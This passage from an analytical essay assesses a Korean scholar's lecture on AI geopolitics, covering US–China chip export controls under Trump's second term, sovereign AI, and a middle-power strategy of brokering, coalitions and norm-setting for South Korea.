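Lee and Park (이 and 박), researchers at a South Korean defence institute, also see the competition expanding into military security. In *AI-사이버 우위 확보를 위한 미국의 정책 동향과 시사점* ("US Policy Trends for Securing AI and Cyber Superiority, and Their Implications"), they say it began with standards and then turned into economic security when countries used chip supply chains and data as weapons. They cite the American and Israeli air strikes on Iran in February 2026, which they say AI had a leading part in planning and carrying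 out. South Korea's Office of National Security brought together officials from seven agencies in March 2025 to discuss AI threats, according to *「National AI Security Consultative Group」 Launched* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2025).

### The forecast for Trump's second term

Kim gave the lecture four weeks after Donald Trump's election in November 2024. He predicted that the new administration would loosely regulate big technology companies at home and toughen sanctions on China. Joe Biden's officials had described their export controls as a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict limits on a few technologies. Kim expected the controls to become stricter and cover more technologies.

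The forecast for domestic policy has held up well. On his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and in July 2025 the administration published a plan to strengthen American leadership in AI. Chatham House, a British think tank, describes the Stargate Project, a $500 billion investment in American AI infrastructure, as part of a strategy of spending at home while trying to hold China back. In September 2026 Trump was still stressing the need to stay ahead of China. In *AI 위험론 정치권까지 번졌다…트럼프 '경쟁' vs 오바마 '안전'* ("AI Risk Debate Spreads to Politics: Trump's 'Competition' vs Obama's 'Safety'"), the journalist Kim Dong-won (김, 2026) contrasts this with Barack Obama's call for Democrats to prepare for AI's risks and economic shocks. Loose regulation may therefore not outlast this administration.

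Kim's forecast of tighter US restrictions on China was less accurate, at least in 2025. In April the Trump administration began requiring a licence for Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China. In July it agreed to license the sales, and in December Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government got a share of the revenue. Kim had noted in the same lecture that Trump treats alliances as transactions, but he did not apply this to China.

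This matters for South Korea because a predictable conflict is easier to plan for. If Washington can relax its controls as part of a deal, an American competitor may win the Chinese customers that a Korean company gave up to please the Americans.

### Kim's strategy for South Korea

Kim thinks South Korea starts from a fairly strong position. In the lecture he ranks it sixth in the world in AI technology and in the top ten for talent, although Koreans made little use of AI and many specialists were leaving. He also points to the country's semiconductor industry, its large AI models and its own search engine, which only four countries have. He exaggerates when he claims that no other country has its own alternative to Microsoft Word, since Japan has Ichitaro and China has WPS. Still, few countries of South Korea's size have kept so much of their software market from American companies.

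Kim's strategy adapts the three options for a middle power from his work on cyber security: brokering, building coalitions and complementing the existing order.

As a broker, South Korea would work between closed and open AI developers, and its companies would look for gaps that the largest developers leave, especially in applications. One attraction is that the division between closed and open developers does not follow the US–China divide, since Meta and Alibaba are both on the open side. A Korean company could use both kinds of model without siding with either country, unless Washington objected to the Chinese ones. But anyone can download an open model or pay for a closed one without a go-between, so this is hardly brokerage as Kim uses the term, and it makes more sense as a business strategy than as diplomacy.

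Kim's proposed coalition would bring South Korea and developing countries together over sovereign AI, meaning AI models, data and computing that a country controls itself. KEI's *The Sovereign AI Debate and Prospects of “Korean” AI* traces the idea to a February 2024 speech by Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who argued that every country should produce its own intelligence because AI "codifies your culture". The idea gained attention in Seoul after news reports about how ChatGPT answered a question on who owns Dokdo, a group of islets that South Korea controls and Japan claims. Kim proposes that South Korea help develop models for smaller languages and win partners in the Global South, where many countries have the same concern.

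Huang had an obvious commercial interest in this, because a country that builds its own AI usually has to buy Nvidia's chips. Kim's early work on Wintelism explains this dependence well. A government that owns its model can still depend on Nvidia, just as NEC depended on Intel for computers sold under its own name. Sovereign AI gives a country control over its data and the model's answers about Dokdo, but much less control over the hardware.

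The Diplomat (2025) reported on a similar plan in Seoul for a "Third Way", in which South Korea would offer countries in the Middle East and Southeast Asia joint development, technology transfer and respect for their data sovereignty. This plan is more concrete than Kim's, and it gives partners a reason to choose a Korean offer over a cheaper open model from China.

Kim's third proposal is that South Korea suggest norms acceptable to both Western and non-Western states. These would balance regulation with innovation, narrow the gap in access to AI and go beyond security to a vision of "AI peace". He also recommends hosting international conferences, which South Korea has done before. CSIS's *AI Security Strategy and South Korea's Challenges* recounts that South Korea announced a declaration on safe, innovative and inclusive AI at the Seoul summit of May 2024. The country also hosted a summit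 on military AI that September, but China did not endorse the final document. Hosting a meeting gives a country much more influence over the agenda than over whether the great powers accept the result. South Korea had the same trouble in cyber security ten years earlier.

### A game of scale

Kim supports building AI at home, partly for national security, but warns that domestic capability is not enough because AI is a "game of scale". In September 2024, South Korea's National AI Committee announced a plan that called for a fifteenfold increase in advanced AI processors and expected private companies to invest 65 trillion won (about $49 billion at the time) between 2024 and 2027. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency preserving choice between the United States and China*, five American companies will probably spend over $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. The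 Korean total for four years is about a fifteenth of that.

Brookings concludes that no group of middle powers could match such spending, so Kim's partners in the Global South can mainly add users, data and languages. These help sell applications but do little to pay for training the largest models.

But China's progress suggests that Kim may overstate the importance of scale. Brookings cites estimates that private AI investment in 2025 was about $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, yet the performance gap between their models had almost closed by March 2026. The Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed funding, so the true difference in investment is smaller. Still, following the leaders closely also seems much cheaper than leading, which is good news for a country like South Korea. South Korea has five "notable" AI models, according to Kwon's figures from the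 same Stanford index.

A middle power could then accept being somewhat behind and concentrate on uses where it has an advantage. Brookings recommends critical and regulated fields, where legal control, security and reliability matter more than cost. Kim's idea of a platform for applied AI is consistent with this approach. The South Korean government has a more ambitious goal. Its February 2026 AI action plan aims to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers and lists twelve fields of work, including computing infrastructure, models, talent and defence. Only one, a "global AI initiative", is international by name, so the plan relies mostly on the domestic effort that Kim considered necessary but insufficient.
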